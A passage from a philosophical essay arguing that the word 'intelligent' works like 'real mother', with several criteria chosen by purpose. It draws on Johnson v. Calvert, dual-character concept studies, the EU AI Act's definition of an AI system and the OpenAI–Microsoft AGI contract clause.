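Lakoff judged his sentences by whether they sounded right to him. *The Scientific Basis of Categorization Studies*, another post on the same blog, objects that one speaker's judgments may be biased and may not hold for others. It contrasts them with a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who timed people as they judged sentences true or false. Adults took 1,012 milliseconds on average for typical members of a category, such as a robin for "bird", and 1,061 for atypical ones, such as an ostrich. The post's author knew of no similar measurements for Lakoff's examples.

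The five invented sentences sound natural, which is good evidence that competent speakers can use "real mother" for different women. The comparison with intelligence requires only that claim. The sentences are weak evidence about how often people use each model or how the mind stores the models.

Vervaeke and Green (1997) argued, on more theoretical grounds, that Lakoff confused concepts with people's folk theories about them. Botanists say that "tree" covers two groups of plants that are only distantly related, while most people find it a good category. Lakoff accepted both accounts, but Vervaeke and Green replied that if two accounts contradict each other, at least one is false. They also asked what chooses between the models. If a further model does the choosing, something must choose that one too, and so on without end. Some other mechanism must therefore select the model, and its role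 is the most important.

Vervaeke and Green didn't discuss "mother", and their first objection has little force against that example. One woman can supply the egg and another give birth without contradiction, unless somebody adds that a child has just one mother. Their second objection is a serious problem for Lakoff's theory of the mind. A pluralist about the word "mother" can accept that objection and say that which model applies depends on why someone is asking, but then has to explain how.

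### One child and three women

Suppose Rosa grew from Grace's egg, Helen carried her and gave birth to her, and Irene has raised her since she was a week old. Rosa is now twenty, and everyone involved knows all this. A friend hears the whole story and asks, "But who is her real mother?"

The friend might want to know a fact that nobody has mentioned, such as whose name is on the birth certificate or whom Rosa calls Mum. Or the friend might be a doctor, in which case the answer is Grace if the concern is an inherited disease, Helen if it is an infection during pregnancy, and Irene if it is a fever that Rosa had when she was two. The doctor could ask about any of these without using the word "real".

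The friend might also be asking who deserves to sit in the front row at Rosa's wedding. People who know every fact about the three women can disagree about that, and a dictionary won't help them. Or the friend might be asking how people should use the word "mother" from now on. The philosopher Finn asks whether mothers must be women and must have given birth, because she wants a way of naming parents that includes transgender people. This question about a word matters because the answer affects how people treat one another.

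If the friend rejects all these suggestions and still wants to know which woman is *really* the mother, it is hard to say what an answer would add. Rosa's medical risks, her childhood and her affections would be the same whether motherhood consisted in the genetic tie, which would make only Grace the mother, or in giving birth.

### Johnson v. Calvert

Judges sometimes have to answer the question anyway. In the Supreme Court of California's *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), two women each claimed to be the mother of the same boy. Crispina Calvert had a hysterectomy in 1984 but could still produce eggs. In January 1990, she and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson, a nurse. Anna would carry an embryo made from the couple's egg and sperm and give up all parental rights to the child. The Calverts would pay her $10,000 in instalments and buy a $200,000 insurance policy on her life.

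The arrangement went wrong within months. Mark learned that Anna hadn't told them about several stillbirths and miscarriages. Anna felt that the couple had done too little to get the insurance and had abandoned her when she went into early labour in June. In July she threatened to keep the child unless they paid the rest of the money. Each side sued to establish its claim to the child, who was born on 19 September 1990.

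By the time of the trial, both sides agreed that the egg was Crispina's and that Anna had given birth, so the judges had to make what they called a "purely legal determination". California had passed the relevant law, the Uniform Parentage Act, in 1975 to end the legal distinction between legitimate and illegitimate children, well before disputes of this kind were common. Under the Act, a woman could establish that she was a child's natural (non-adoptive) mother either by proving that she had given birth or by using the rules for establishing fatherhood, which allowed blood tests. Anna qualified in the first way and Crispina in the second, but California recognised only one natural mother for each child.

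A lower appeal court had avoided a tie by ruling that the Act required a woman to show through blood tests that she was the natural mother before giving birth could count. This resembles the one-property view of intelligence, because it treats birth as only a sign of the genetic link. The Supreme Court of California rejected that reading of the Act. It also considered an old legal maxim that gestation demonstrates who the mother is. A legal scholar had pointed out that the maxim is ambiguous, because birth might be part of what makes someone a mother or might only be perfect evidence of a genetic relationship. Nobody had needed to choose between these readings, because for centuries both had given the same answer. The judges found nothing in the Act to show which was correct.

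They broke the tie by asking what the two women had intended. They held that when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child she would raise as her own. By this test, Crispina was the natural mother. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the vote was six to one and that the case was the first in the nation to decide between the two kinds of claim.

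Anna's lawyer told the court that "it tortures the English language" to say that a woman who was never pregnant meets the traditional definition of a mother, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Cool to O.C. Surrogate Mother’s Case*. Crispina's supporters could have said the same about a woman with no genetic link to the child. The majority didn't try to settle which side was using the word "mother" correctly.

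Under a footnote to the judgment, a woman who gives birth to a child from a donated egg and intends to raise the child is the natural mother. The two women's biological roles are the same as Crispina's and Anna's, but here the woman who gives birth counts as the mother, as she did for Lakoff's fourth speaker.

Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented, thought the majority had undervalued pregnancy. The majority argued the child would not exist without the Calverts' intention, and she replied that he would not exist without Anna either. She distinguished genetic, gestational and social motherhood, and wanted the trial court to choose whichever woman would be best for the child. The majority answered that she was confusing parentage with custody, since judges have to decide who a child's parents are before deciding who should look after him. Kennard denied that she was deciding custody. The two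 sides disagreed about what a rule on motherhood should achieve, and neither thought more facts about the pregnancy would settle the argument.

The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that the boy had two mothers. The majority rejected this partly because recognising Anna would diminish Crispina's role, not because the word "mother" ruled it out. California has since changed its law so that judges can sometimes recognise more than two parents.

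Other laws treat different women as the mother for different purposes. Under Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, the woman who carried a child is its mother at birth, even if the egg was someone else's, so she goes on the first birth certificate. A registrar needs an answer within weeks, and it is usually easy to find out who gave birth. The couple who arranged the pregnancy can later apply for a court order that makes them the legal parents, and the registrar then records the birth again under their names. In English adoption law, an adopted man's adoptive mother is his mother for nearly every legal purpose, but the woman who gave birth to him still counts as his mother under the marriage rules, so he may not marry her.

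### From "real mother" to "really intelligent"

The two questions correspond fairly closely:

| | "Who is the real mother?" | "Is a thermostat really intelligent?" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual case | One woman supplies the egg, gives birth and raises the child | One adult gets results, learns, understands and has goals |
| What separates the properties | Adoption, egg donation and surrogacy | Machines and some animals |
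| Agreed facts | Who did what | How the device works and how steady it keeps the room |
| Rival criteria | Genes, birth, upbringing and intention | Achievement and inner working |
| One-property view | Birth is only a sign of the genetic tie | Achievement is only a sign of an underlying capacity |
| More specific words | "Genetic mother", "birth mother" | "Regulates temperature", "understands" |
| What may still be in dispute | Who should have parental rights | What credit or trust the device deserves |

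Nora is like someone who says that Helen is Rosa's mother because she gave birth to her, and Viktor is like someone who says that Grace is Rosa's mother because she provided the egg. Each of the people arguing about Rosa has a reasonable criterion and can accept everything the other says about what happened. If they called Helen her "birth mother" and Grace her "genetic mother", they would have nothing left to argue about unless they cared about something else, such as Rosa's inheritance.

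The court case is also a warning for pluralists. "Who is the natural mother?" remained a serious question even after both sides agreed on the biology, because the law gave rights to only one woman. If a law gave rights or duties to "intelligent systems", a court might likewise have to choose a criterion, and its choice would have practical consequences for the losing side. But the judges would be deciding what the law should do rather than discovering what intelligence is.

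### Where the comparison breaks down

Under California law only one of the two women could be the mother, so Crispina could win only if Anna lost. No similar rule forces a choice about the thermostat. Saying that it achieves something but understands nothing denies no one credit, so in this respect the dispute should be easier to resolve.

Another difference is that all five models of motherhood concern a woman's relation to other people. An exact copy of Crispina, made this morning, would be nobody's mother. "Mother" is therefore a good example of a word with several criteria, but they are all extrinsic in the sense that weight is, so the case for having both extrinsic and intrinsic criteria needs other support.

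The most important difference is that people know what makes someone a genetic, birth or adoptive mother, and how to check. A blood test ruled out Anna as the genetic mother, and the people in the delivery room could see who gave birth. There is no agreed test for understanding. McCarthy and Searle disagreed even about a thermostat, whose workings are well understood. Someone can describe what a current AI agent achieves and much of how it works and still not know whether it understands anything.

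Splitting "mother" into several words produces questions that people can answer. Splitting "intelligence" also produces some easy questions, such as how steady the room's temperature is, but at least one, whether the system understands, may be as hard as the original. "Understanding" might itself cover several properties and need splitting too. The fourth step of the argument for pluralism applies only once the facts are known. When Viktor asks whether an AI agent understands, he could be asking about a fact that nobody knows how to establish.

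This difference may not be permanent. The genetic sense of "mother" was also obscure for most of history. Aristotle thought the mother supplied a child's material and the father its form, and nobody had seen a mammal's egg until Karl Ernst von Baer found one in 1827. People used the word successfully for thousands of years before they knew what a mother contributed. Research might clarify "understanding" in the same way.

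### "Real" as a judgment of value

People also use "real" and "true" to say that something lives up to an ideal. Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013), in *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, proposed that some concepts have two criteria for membership, a set of concrete features and an abstract value that those features normally serve. For example, a scientist runs experiments and writes papers, activities that normally serve the pursuit of knowledge about the world. Someone could do all of this for the salary without caring whether the results are true.

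Knobe and colleagues ran five experiments and included "mother" among the seven concepts they tested, along with scientist, art, criminal, teacher, rock music and love. In one experiment, people read short descriptions, including one of George, who runs studies for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. They then rated two statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and the second was that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one.

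The researchers compared these concepts with two other groups. In one description, a pharmacist did her job properly but had no interest in medicine or in helping people. In another, an animal looked exactly like a zebra but had a donkey's DNA.

| Kind of concept | Example | "There is a sense in which it is one" | "It is not truly one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual character | Scientist | Just above the midpoint | Just above the midpoint |
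| Control | Pharmacist | High | Low |
| Natural kind | Zebra | Low | High |

On average, then, people half-accepted both statements about concepts like "scientist", while for the others they favoured one statement over the other.

This suggests another way to understand Lakoff's second sentence. A woman who doubts that she could be a real mother to her child may know that she would be the child's mother but fear that she would be a bad one, without using a different definition of "mother". In *Jack is a True Scientist*, Del Pinal and Reuter argue that the value in question is a commitment to fulfilling a role's idealised function. This fits her sentence well, since commitment is what she thinks she might lack.

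In *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, Phillips and Plunkett (2023) doubt that these concepts form a special class. In three studies, they found that supposedly ordinary words could produce the same mixed ratings, and that the supposedly special words sometimes didn't. Changing the conversation around a description could also change the result, even when the description's wording stayed the same. The special words produced the pattern on average, but most didn't produce it individually. Phillips and Plunkett think general flexibility in how people use language may explain all of this.

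Their results weaken the claim that "mother" has a value built into its meaning, but people may still use "real mother" to express a value. The results suggest that people can do this with many words in the right context, which makes it more likely that they can do it with "intelligent", which wasn't among the original seven words.

Viktor could be doing this when he says the thermostat isn't really intelligent. He may admire insight and object to using the same word for a metal strip. Nora could then agree with him about how the thermostat works and what each of them means by "intelligent", but still disagree about what deserves admiration, so their dispute wouldn't be about a word. Del Pinal and Reuter's version is harder to apply here, though, because it involves commitment to a role, such as scientist or mother, and being intelligent isn't a role.

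### Jade

The example of jade shows that a word can cover two things without anyone knowing. "Mother" doesn't show this, because people have always known that giving birth to a child is different from bringing it up. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, look so alike that nobody knew how they differed until Damour analysed them. Jadeite is mostly a compound of sodium, aluminium, silicon and oxygen, while nephrite contains calcium and magnesium instead of the sodium and aluminium. A person and an AI model that solve the same problem might likewise do it by unrelated processes.

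Jade is another case in which something new resembled what a word already covered. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite reached them from Burma in the eighteenth century. Nothing about nephrite forced them to count the new stone as jade. Even if chemists had announced at the time that the two stones differed, buyers would still have had to decide whether the difference mattered. AI systems are similarly new cases for the word "intelligent".

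"Is it real jade?" is still a good question, because both minerals are real jade and green glass isn't. Someone can likewise ask whether a machine is really intelligent in order to rule out fraud. In the eighteenth century, Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. A spectator could correctly doubt that the machine was really playing chess without having a theory of intelligence.

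Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that even words for natural substances are less simple than the comparison with gold suggests. They asked people about a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a different chemical composition. People used two sets of criteria to judge whether it was water, not composition alone, although philosophers usually expect them to say that it isn't water. So if researchers found the mechanism behind intelligence, others might also refuse, like Viktor, to reserve the word "intelligence" for that mechanism.

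Jade is in one way a worse comparison for intelligence than "mother", because a piece of jade is normally only one of the two minerals. An ordinary adult has all the properties that people associate with intelligence, just as most mothers fit all five models.

### Submarines

In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that fish swim and submarines don't, although both move through water. The Russian verb *plavat'* covers fish, swimmers and ships. A Russian and an English engineer could therefore know the same facts about a submarine and still describe it differently.

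The question of whether submarines swim shows more clearly than "mother" that a choice of word can have no consequences. Calling what a submarine does "swimming" doesn't affect anyone's rights or offend anyone. "Swimming" also has something close to the two kinds of criterion that "mother" lacks. It can mean getting through the water, which a submarine does very well, or moving one's body in a certain way, which a submarine doesn't do at all.

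But Dijkstra's comparison depends on thinking being like swimming. Engineers know how a submarine's propeller works, and nobody wonders whether it has some further property that would make its movement count as swimming. People do wonder whether an AI system understands or feels anything, and the answer could affect how they ought to treat it. The comparison works well for a thermostat because there is little left to find out about one. Applying it to a system whose inner workings are still partly unknown means assuming that the open questions are only about words, which is the point in dispute.

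## How a purpose selects a criterion

A doctor tracing an inherited disease and a registrar filling in a birth certificate may name different women as Rosa's mother, because each task makes a different meaning of "mother" relevant. The third step of the argument for pluralism about "intelligent" is that this word works the same way, and the purpose of asking whether something is intelligent determines which property to ask about.

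One way to find the relevant property is to check which facts would change the decision. Suppose a landlord wants the most intelligent thermostat for a flat. She would reject a model if she learned that it lets the temperature drift by four degrees, but not if she learned that philosophers disagree about whether it has beliefs. Her criterion is performance, even if she has never thought about what "intelligent" means.

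Viktor wants to know whether a thermostat is intelligent, but not because he is buying one. A pluralist can ask him what he hopes to find out, and if he says "whether it understands anything", then understanding is the criterion. But he might say that he wants to know what intelligence is, and that the answer doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. An electrician chooses a metal for how well it conducts and a jeweller chooses one for how it looks, but gold has 79 protons whatever either of them wants. Viktor is right if intelligence has a hidden nature, as gold does. The third step therefore depends on the second, which denies that any one of the properties is the only correct meaning of "intelligence".

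### The householder and the repairer

The computer scientist Richard Sutton applied this approach to thermostats in a 2016 essay, *The Definition of Intelligence*. According to Matuschak's notes on the essay (*Rich Sutton*), Sutton began with McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. That definition doesn't explain what it takes to have a goal, or whether a thermostat has one. Sutton borrowed Dennett's answer, that having a goal depends partly on the observer. He called a system goal-seeking if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

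A householder does best to think of the thermostat as having the goal of keeping the house at a certain temperature. She can turn the dial to 22 and expect a warmer room without knowing how the thermostat works. A repairer does better to think about the mechanism, because thinking about the goal won't help him find the dirt on the contact that is blocking the current.

The same person may need both descriptions, because the best one depends on the task. Someone whose rooms are too hot might first ask whether the thermostat wrongly "believes" the rooms are cold, perhaps because it hangs in a draught. If it doesn't, the next step is to check the machinery, such as the furnace's switch, and talking about beliefs no longer helps. McCarthy, who ascribed beliefs to thermostats, agreed that mending a broken alarm clock requires thinking about its physical parts.

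Whether mental terms are useful also depends on the machine. In his 1983 draft, McCarthy imagined a climate controller that knows what temperature each member of a family likes and works out a compromise when several are in a room. Someone who finds the room too hot might guess that a valve is stuck, that the controller ranks Grandpa higher and expects him soon, that it has mistaken them for Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what they like. Each guess suggests a different remedy, and a child who couldn't read the manual could still say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now." McCarthy approved of mental terms when they convey something that people can't say as conveniently another way, which they often would for this controller but rarely do for a metal strip.

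Sutton's definition implies that a thermostat can be goal-seeking for the householder but not for the repairer at the same moment, just as a suitcase can be too heavy for a child but not for an adult. The suitcase's weight and the child's strength are still matters of fact, and so is whether the householder predicts the temperature better by thinking about goals.

### A planet and a laser cutter

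In an online discussion, one participant argued that people have to know what they need the word "intelligence" for before they can define it. Deciding whether a machine is intelligent enough to explore a planet by itself, for example, requires a different definition from deciding whether it is intelligent enough to use a laser cutter.

A machine exploring Mars needs to be general and able to learn, because a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to get there and the machine has to deal with surprises before anyone on Earth can help. A laser cutter does much the same job all day, but a single mistake can blind someone, so it needs to be reliable at that one task.

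Another participant objected that both questions were really about safety, because a clever machine doesn't necessarily share people's values. They preferred to ask whether the machine could do useful research if left alone on the planet, and whether it could use the cutter correctly. Participants also discussed whether rarely causing harm by accident makes a machine more intelligent. Someone pointed out that a pocket calculator almost never gives a bad result by accident, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent.

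The objector is right that trusting a machine involves more than its intelligence. Many laser cutters have a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the lid. This switch is about as simple as a thermostat, and it may protect people better than a clever controller would. Anyone who asked only how intelligent the cutter was would overlook it. The property that matters for a purpose can therefore be one that hardly anyone would call intelligence, and then it is better to drop the word. But the objector's two replacement questions still concern different abilities, so the original point still holds when safety is set aside.

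### Carnap's four requirements

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how people can replace a vague concept with a more exact one. He called this *explication*, and gave four requirements for the new concept:

- *Similarity*: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed.
- *Exactness*: it comes with clear rules for its use.
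- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state many general laws.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Temperature is one of Carnap's examples. A cellar at 12°C feels warm in January and cool in July, so "warm" is a poor guide to what a thermometer will show. Physicists replaced it with a quantity that doesn't depend on how the cellar feels. This quantity was less similar to the everyday concept, but with it physicists could state laws about how gases and metals expand, and manufacturers could put numbers on a thermostat's dial. Carnap thought we should ask whether an explication is satisfactory and whether another would be more so, and that it made little sense to ask whether it is true.

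He was thinking mainly of science, where a fruitful concept leads to laws. For someone making a practical decision, a fruitful concept is one that helps with that decision, which is how purpose enters explication.

The landlord could explicate "intelligent" as "keeps this flat close to the set temperature without burning more gas". She could try each thermostat for a week and record how far the temperature strays and how much gas the furnace uses. Her concept is exact and simple, and it helps her predict comfort and bills in similar flats. It only loosely resembles the ordinary concept, but it keeps the idea of getting good results by responding to circumstances.

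An intrinsic criterion would serve a thermostat buyer badly. Suppose one thermostat contains a good model of the household's habits and another only a metal strip, but they keep the flat equally steady on the same amount of gas. The model makes no difference to what she is paying for. She might still look inside to find out which one will last longer, but she would be using what she found as evidence of future performance, which is an extrinsic criterion.

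Legg and Hutter gave a much more ambitious explication of the same kind. Their measure is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, and fruitful enough that Leike and Hutter have proved theorems about it. But the landlord can't use it, because nobody can compute the scores.

How much similarity an explication needs is often the hardest thing to agree on. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence in terms of coping with too little knowledge and too few resources. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) like that this definition requires more than completing tasks. A shellfish fixed to a rock can thrive on simple strategies because its goals are simple and its surroundings stable, and they call this the "Resilient Idiot" approach. A thermostat in an ordinary house fits this description. But Crosby and Shevlin think the definition is too restrictive, because it risks leaving out what they call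 a "Resilient Expert", a system with extensive knowledge and several ways of solving any problem it meets. On Carnap's view this is a drawback, but not necessarily a reason to reject the definition. A researcher who wants to build machines that cope with the unexpected might accept it, while an employer choosing among experts would not.

Suppose someone wants to know which things deserve moral concern, meaning that people should avoid harming them for their own sake. The landlord's criterion would give bad answers. A newborn achieves almost nothing, and a person with total paralysis may achieve very little, but neither matters less for that reason. The lookup-table machine could beg for mercy in perfect English, because somebody put the words on its list. An exact copy of a thermostat would regulate nothing while it sat in a drawer, but if thermostats could suffer, it could too.

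Moral standing seems to depend on whether the thing has experiences, or perhaps on whether it can reason and choose its own goals, as philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant believe. Both criteria are intrinsic. Behaviour can be evidence for them. A dog's yelp is a good reason to think that it is in pain, but the yelp isn't what makes the pain matter. A few philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, argue instead that moral standing comes from relationships with others, so on their view even the purpose of deciding moral standing could lead to an extrinsic criterion.

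| Requirement | Steady heat for the gas used | Capacity for experience |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Loose | Loose |
| Exactness | High | Low, because nobody has an agreed test |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts comfort and bills | Identifies what people could hurt |
| Simplicity | High | Easy to state, hard to apply |

The capacity for experience may be so different from intelligence that using one word for both is a mistake. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He would have told someone deciding what deserves moral concern to stop asking about intelligence. A Kantian has a better reason to keep the word, since reasoning is part of what most people mean by "intelligence".

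### A thermostat under the EU's AI Act

Legislators have had to choose a criterion for a practical purpose. The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", apart from separate rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots, so legislators had to define "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the Act's definition into seven elements. The guidelines don't use a thermostat as an example, but the elements are easy to apply to one.

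| Element | Metal-strip thermostat | Digital thermostat with a fixed rule | Thermostat trained on a household's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts after release (optional) | No | No | Yes |
| Has an objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate its outputs | No | No | Probably |
| Outputs such as decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
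| Can influence its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Not an AI system | Not an AI system | Probably an AI system |

It is doubtful that the metal strip meets the first element, because the Commission requires an AI system to be "computationally driven". A digital thermostat meets this requirement but fails on inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An engineer who programs a chip to start the furnace at 19 degrees and stop it at 20 has written that kind of rule.

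A system that learns can still fall outside the definition. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. A thermostat that averaged the household's wake-up times from last week would probably be excluded too, but one that found complicated patterns in the weather, the day of the week and the family's movements would probably meet the definition.

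The EU AI Act's drafters wanted its definition of AI to exclude the simple thermostat. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered software that used any of a long list of techniques, including "statistical approaches" and "expert systems". According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), it was so broad that it risked catching many straightforward systems. When the member states' governments narrowed the definition in 2022, they wanted clear criteria for telling AI from simpler software, as the European Commission's *Council of EU* explains.

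A thermostat maker might have been little affected by a broad definition, because the Commission expects the Act to impose no duties on the vast majority of AI systems. But the Act classes AI safety components in the supply of heating as high-risk, so a broad definition could have brought some very simple devices in heating plants under rules that legislators wrote for much less predictable machines.

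Others wanted the law to do something different. AlgorithmWatch warned in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* that a narrow definition would "dramatically water down the AI Act". If a computer wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person is no better off because a bank employee wrote the rule by hand. If the purpose is to protect people from bad automated decisions, the origin of the rule matters much less than the decision's effect on them. The origin matters more if the purpose is to find out who can explain the decision, since a person who wrote a rule can usually give the reason for it, while a trained system may surprise its own developers.

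The definition fits neither kind of criterion neatly, because part of it concerns a system's history. Suppose two identical heating controllers contain the same table of a thousand settings, but an engineer wrote one table by hand and a learning program produced the other from years of data. The controllers have the same intrinsic properties and achieve the same results, but the second has a much better claim to be an AI system, because the Commission considers how developers build a system as well as how it runs.

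The boundary is also hard to follow in places. Lawyers complained in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) that the examples in the draft guidelines lacked an obvious underlying logic. The final version has the same problem. The Commission lists search methods among the techniques that can make something an AI system, but treats a chess program that uses *minimax* as ordinary software. Minimax is a search method, in which the program looks ahead on the assumption that each player will choose the best move. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied heavily on this kind of search, so it might not count as AI. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

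### AGI as a contract term

A great deal of money once depended on the definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In 2019, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the history of this arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

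OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This extrinsic criterion suits a company whose stated mission is to spread the benefits of AI, because those benefits come from what the systems do. But it is much too vague to determine when a contract between two companies ends. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance against this definition before it was in real-world use, and how to put an economic value on many jobs.

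In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more exact test the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is absurd as an account of intelligence, because a mediocre system with few competitors might pass sooner than a brilliant one with many. But accountants can measure profits, and the investors wanted to be sure of their money before Microsoft lost its rights. In Carnap's terms, the companies gave up nearly all similarity for exactness.

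In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft, under which a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The panel's independence would do little good if its members hadn't been told what to judge.

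In April 2026 the companies found a simpler solution. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The companies needed to know when the payments would stop, and a date and a cap determine that better than any definition of intelligence could.

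OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could then use the term much more freely. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, which six months earlier would have sent the question to the panel, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and argues that AGI has become a marketing term.

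### Whether anything goes

If people can choose their purposes, and purposes select criteria, Nora may seem able to make the thermostat intelligent just by picking a suitable purpose. A critic could say that pluralism turns a question about the world into a question about what people want.

Once Nora has chosen her purpose, whether a criterion serves it is a matter of fact. A landlord who judged thermostats by their weight would be mistaken, because heavy thermostats don't keep a flat's temperature any steadier than light ones, and she could find this out in a week. Likewise, Searle's requirement of consciousness may suit someone deciding what can suffer, but it is a bad test of whether a machine could freeze the pipes.

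Scott Alexander defended a similar position in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), an essay on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a biologist telling King Solomon that a whale isn't a fish. Solomon answers that his people's word covers animals that live in the sea, and that this makes sense because the officials in charge of them need boats. He can know that whales breathe air and still group them with herring, because the category helps him decide who gets boats. Alexander compared categories with national borders, which people can draw in different places without making a factual error. But he added that a category containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, because it wouldn't serve any goal that anyone could have.

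Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, put more weight on what makes some boundaries worse than others. In *Where to Draw the Boundary?* and other essays from 2008, he rejected the idea that people may define a word however they like. He argued that a good category groups things that are alike in further ways, so that someone who notices a few of a thing's features can infer the rest. For example, an animal that has warm blood and gives milk almost certainly has lungs too. His made-up word "wiggin" means a person with green eyes and black hair. The word is useless if those two features occur together no more often than by chance and we can't infer anything else about a person from them.

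These two positions are closer than they look. Solomon's category also supports inferences, since anyone told that an animal belongs to it can conclude that catching one will take a boat. The biologist's category supports far more, so most people have good reason to prefer it most of the time. Alexander is right that the king's needs can still justify an exception, but the king can't make a category useful by decree, as Yudkowsky points out.

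Manufacturers often put "smart" on the box of a thermostat that connects to the internet. This use of the word is not false, but buyers may take it to mean that the thermostat will lower their bills. Researchers can measure whether connected thermostats save gas. If these thermostats don't, the word is a poor guide for buyers, even if it helps manufacturers make sales.

None of this shows that one purpose is better than another. Someone might want to classify machines by how amusing they are, and a criterion could serve that purpose perfectly, but other people would have little reason to adopt it. Pluralism therefore leaves some freedom of choice, but much less than the critic fears, because most purposes for asking about intelligence, such as getting work done, staying safe and avoiding cruelty, are widely shared.

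### Conflicting and hidden purposes

A word in a law or contract usually has to serve several people. When their purposes conflict, they may not find a criterion that suits everyone, even if they agree on all the facts. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by not relying on its definition of AI alone. A system that meets the definition faces heavy duties only if its use is also risky, so the definition doesn't have to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. This spares harmless AI the heavy duties, but it also leaves out any dangerous system that falls outside the definition. OpenAI and Microsoft went further and stopped using the disputed word to determine payments.

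Hidden purposes cause more trouble. Suppose a company calls its controller intelligent because it performs well in ordinary houses, and then suggests that customers can leave it in charge of a hospital's heating because it is intelligent. The first use of the word may be fair. The second relies on the first, but performing well in houses is weak evidence of what the controller will do when a hospital's boiler fails. Each criterion might serve an honest purpose, but the company deceives customers by switching between them.

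People can also start with the verdict they want and choose a criterion to fit it. Zack M. Davis, a critic of Alexander's essay, argued in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) that a category drawn for reasons other than making good predictions tends to mislead those who rely on it. This is too strict as a general rule, because a tax office may sensibly group things by how easy they are to count. But it fits cases where a speaker chooses a word's meaning to please or impress listeners who expect the word to inform them.

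Applying the criterion to other cases can expose this. If Viktor says that a thermostat isn't intelligent because somebody else chose its goal, he should say the same of an accountant doing a client's tax return. If he makes an exception for the accountant, he needs a reason that doesn't amount to "because she is a person". Coelho Mollo's threshold passes this check. He chose it to keep the word useful for researchers, and he accepts that it excludes many living things as well as thermostats.

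People can have an honest reason to change their criterion for intelligence. Before Deep Blue, many people thought a machine would need real intelligence to play chess at the highest level, and afterwards many of them said chess had never been a good test. Some may just have disliked the idea of an intelligent machine. But others had used chess as a sign of broad ability, and they learned from Deep Blue that a machine could play superbly without it. They still wanted to identify broad ability, so they gave up a criterion that no longer served that purpose.

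## Testing whether a dispute is only about the word

According to the fourth step of the argument for pluralism about "intelligent", people who have fixed a purpose and know the facts have only a word left to argue about. Anyone can claim this just to end an argument, so it would help to have a way of checking whether it is true.

### The man and the squirrel

In his lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), the philosopher William James describes returning from a walk on a camping trip to find the rest of the party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the other. The man runs round the tree to catch sight of the squirrel, but it moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split on whether he also goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James to give it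 a majority.

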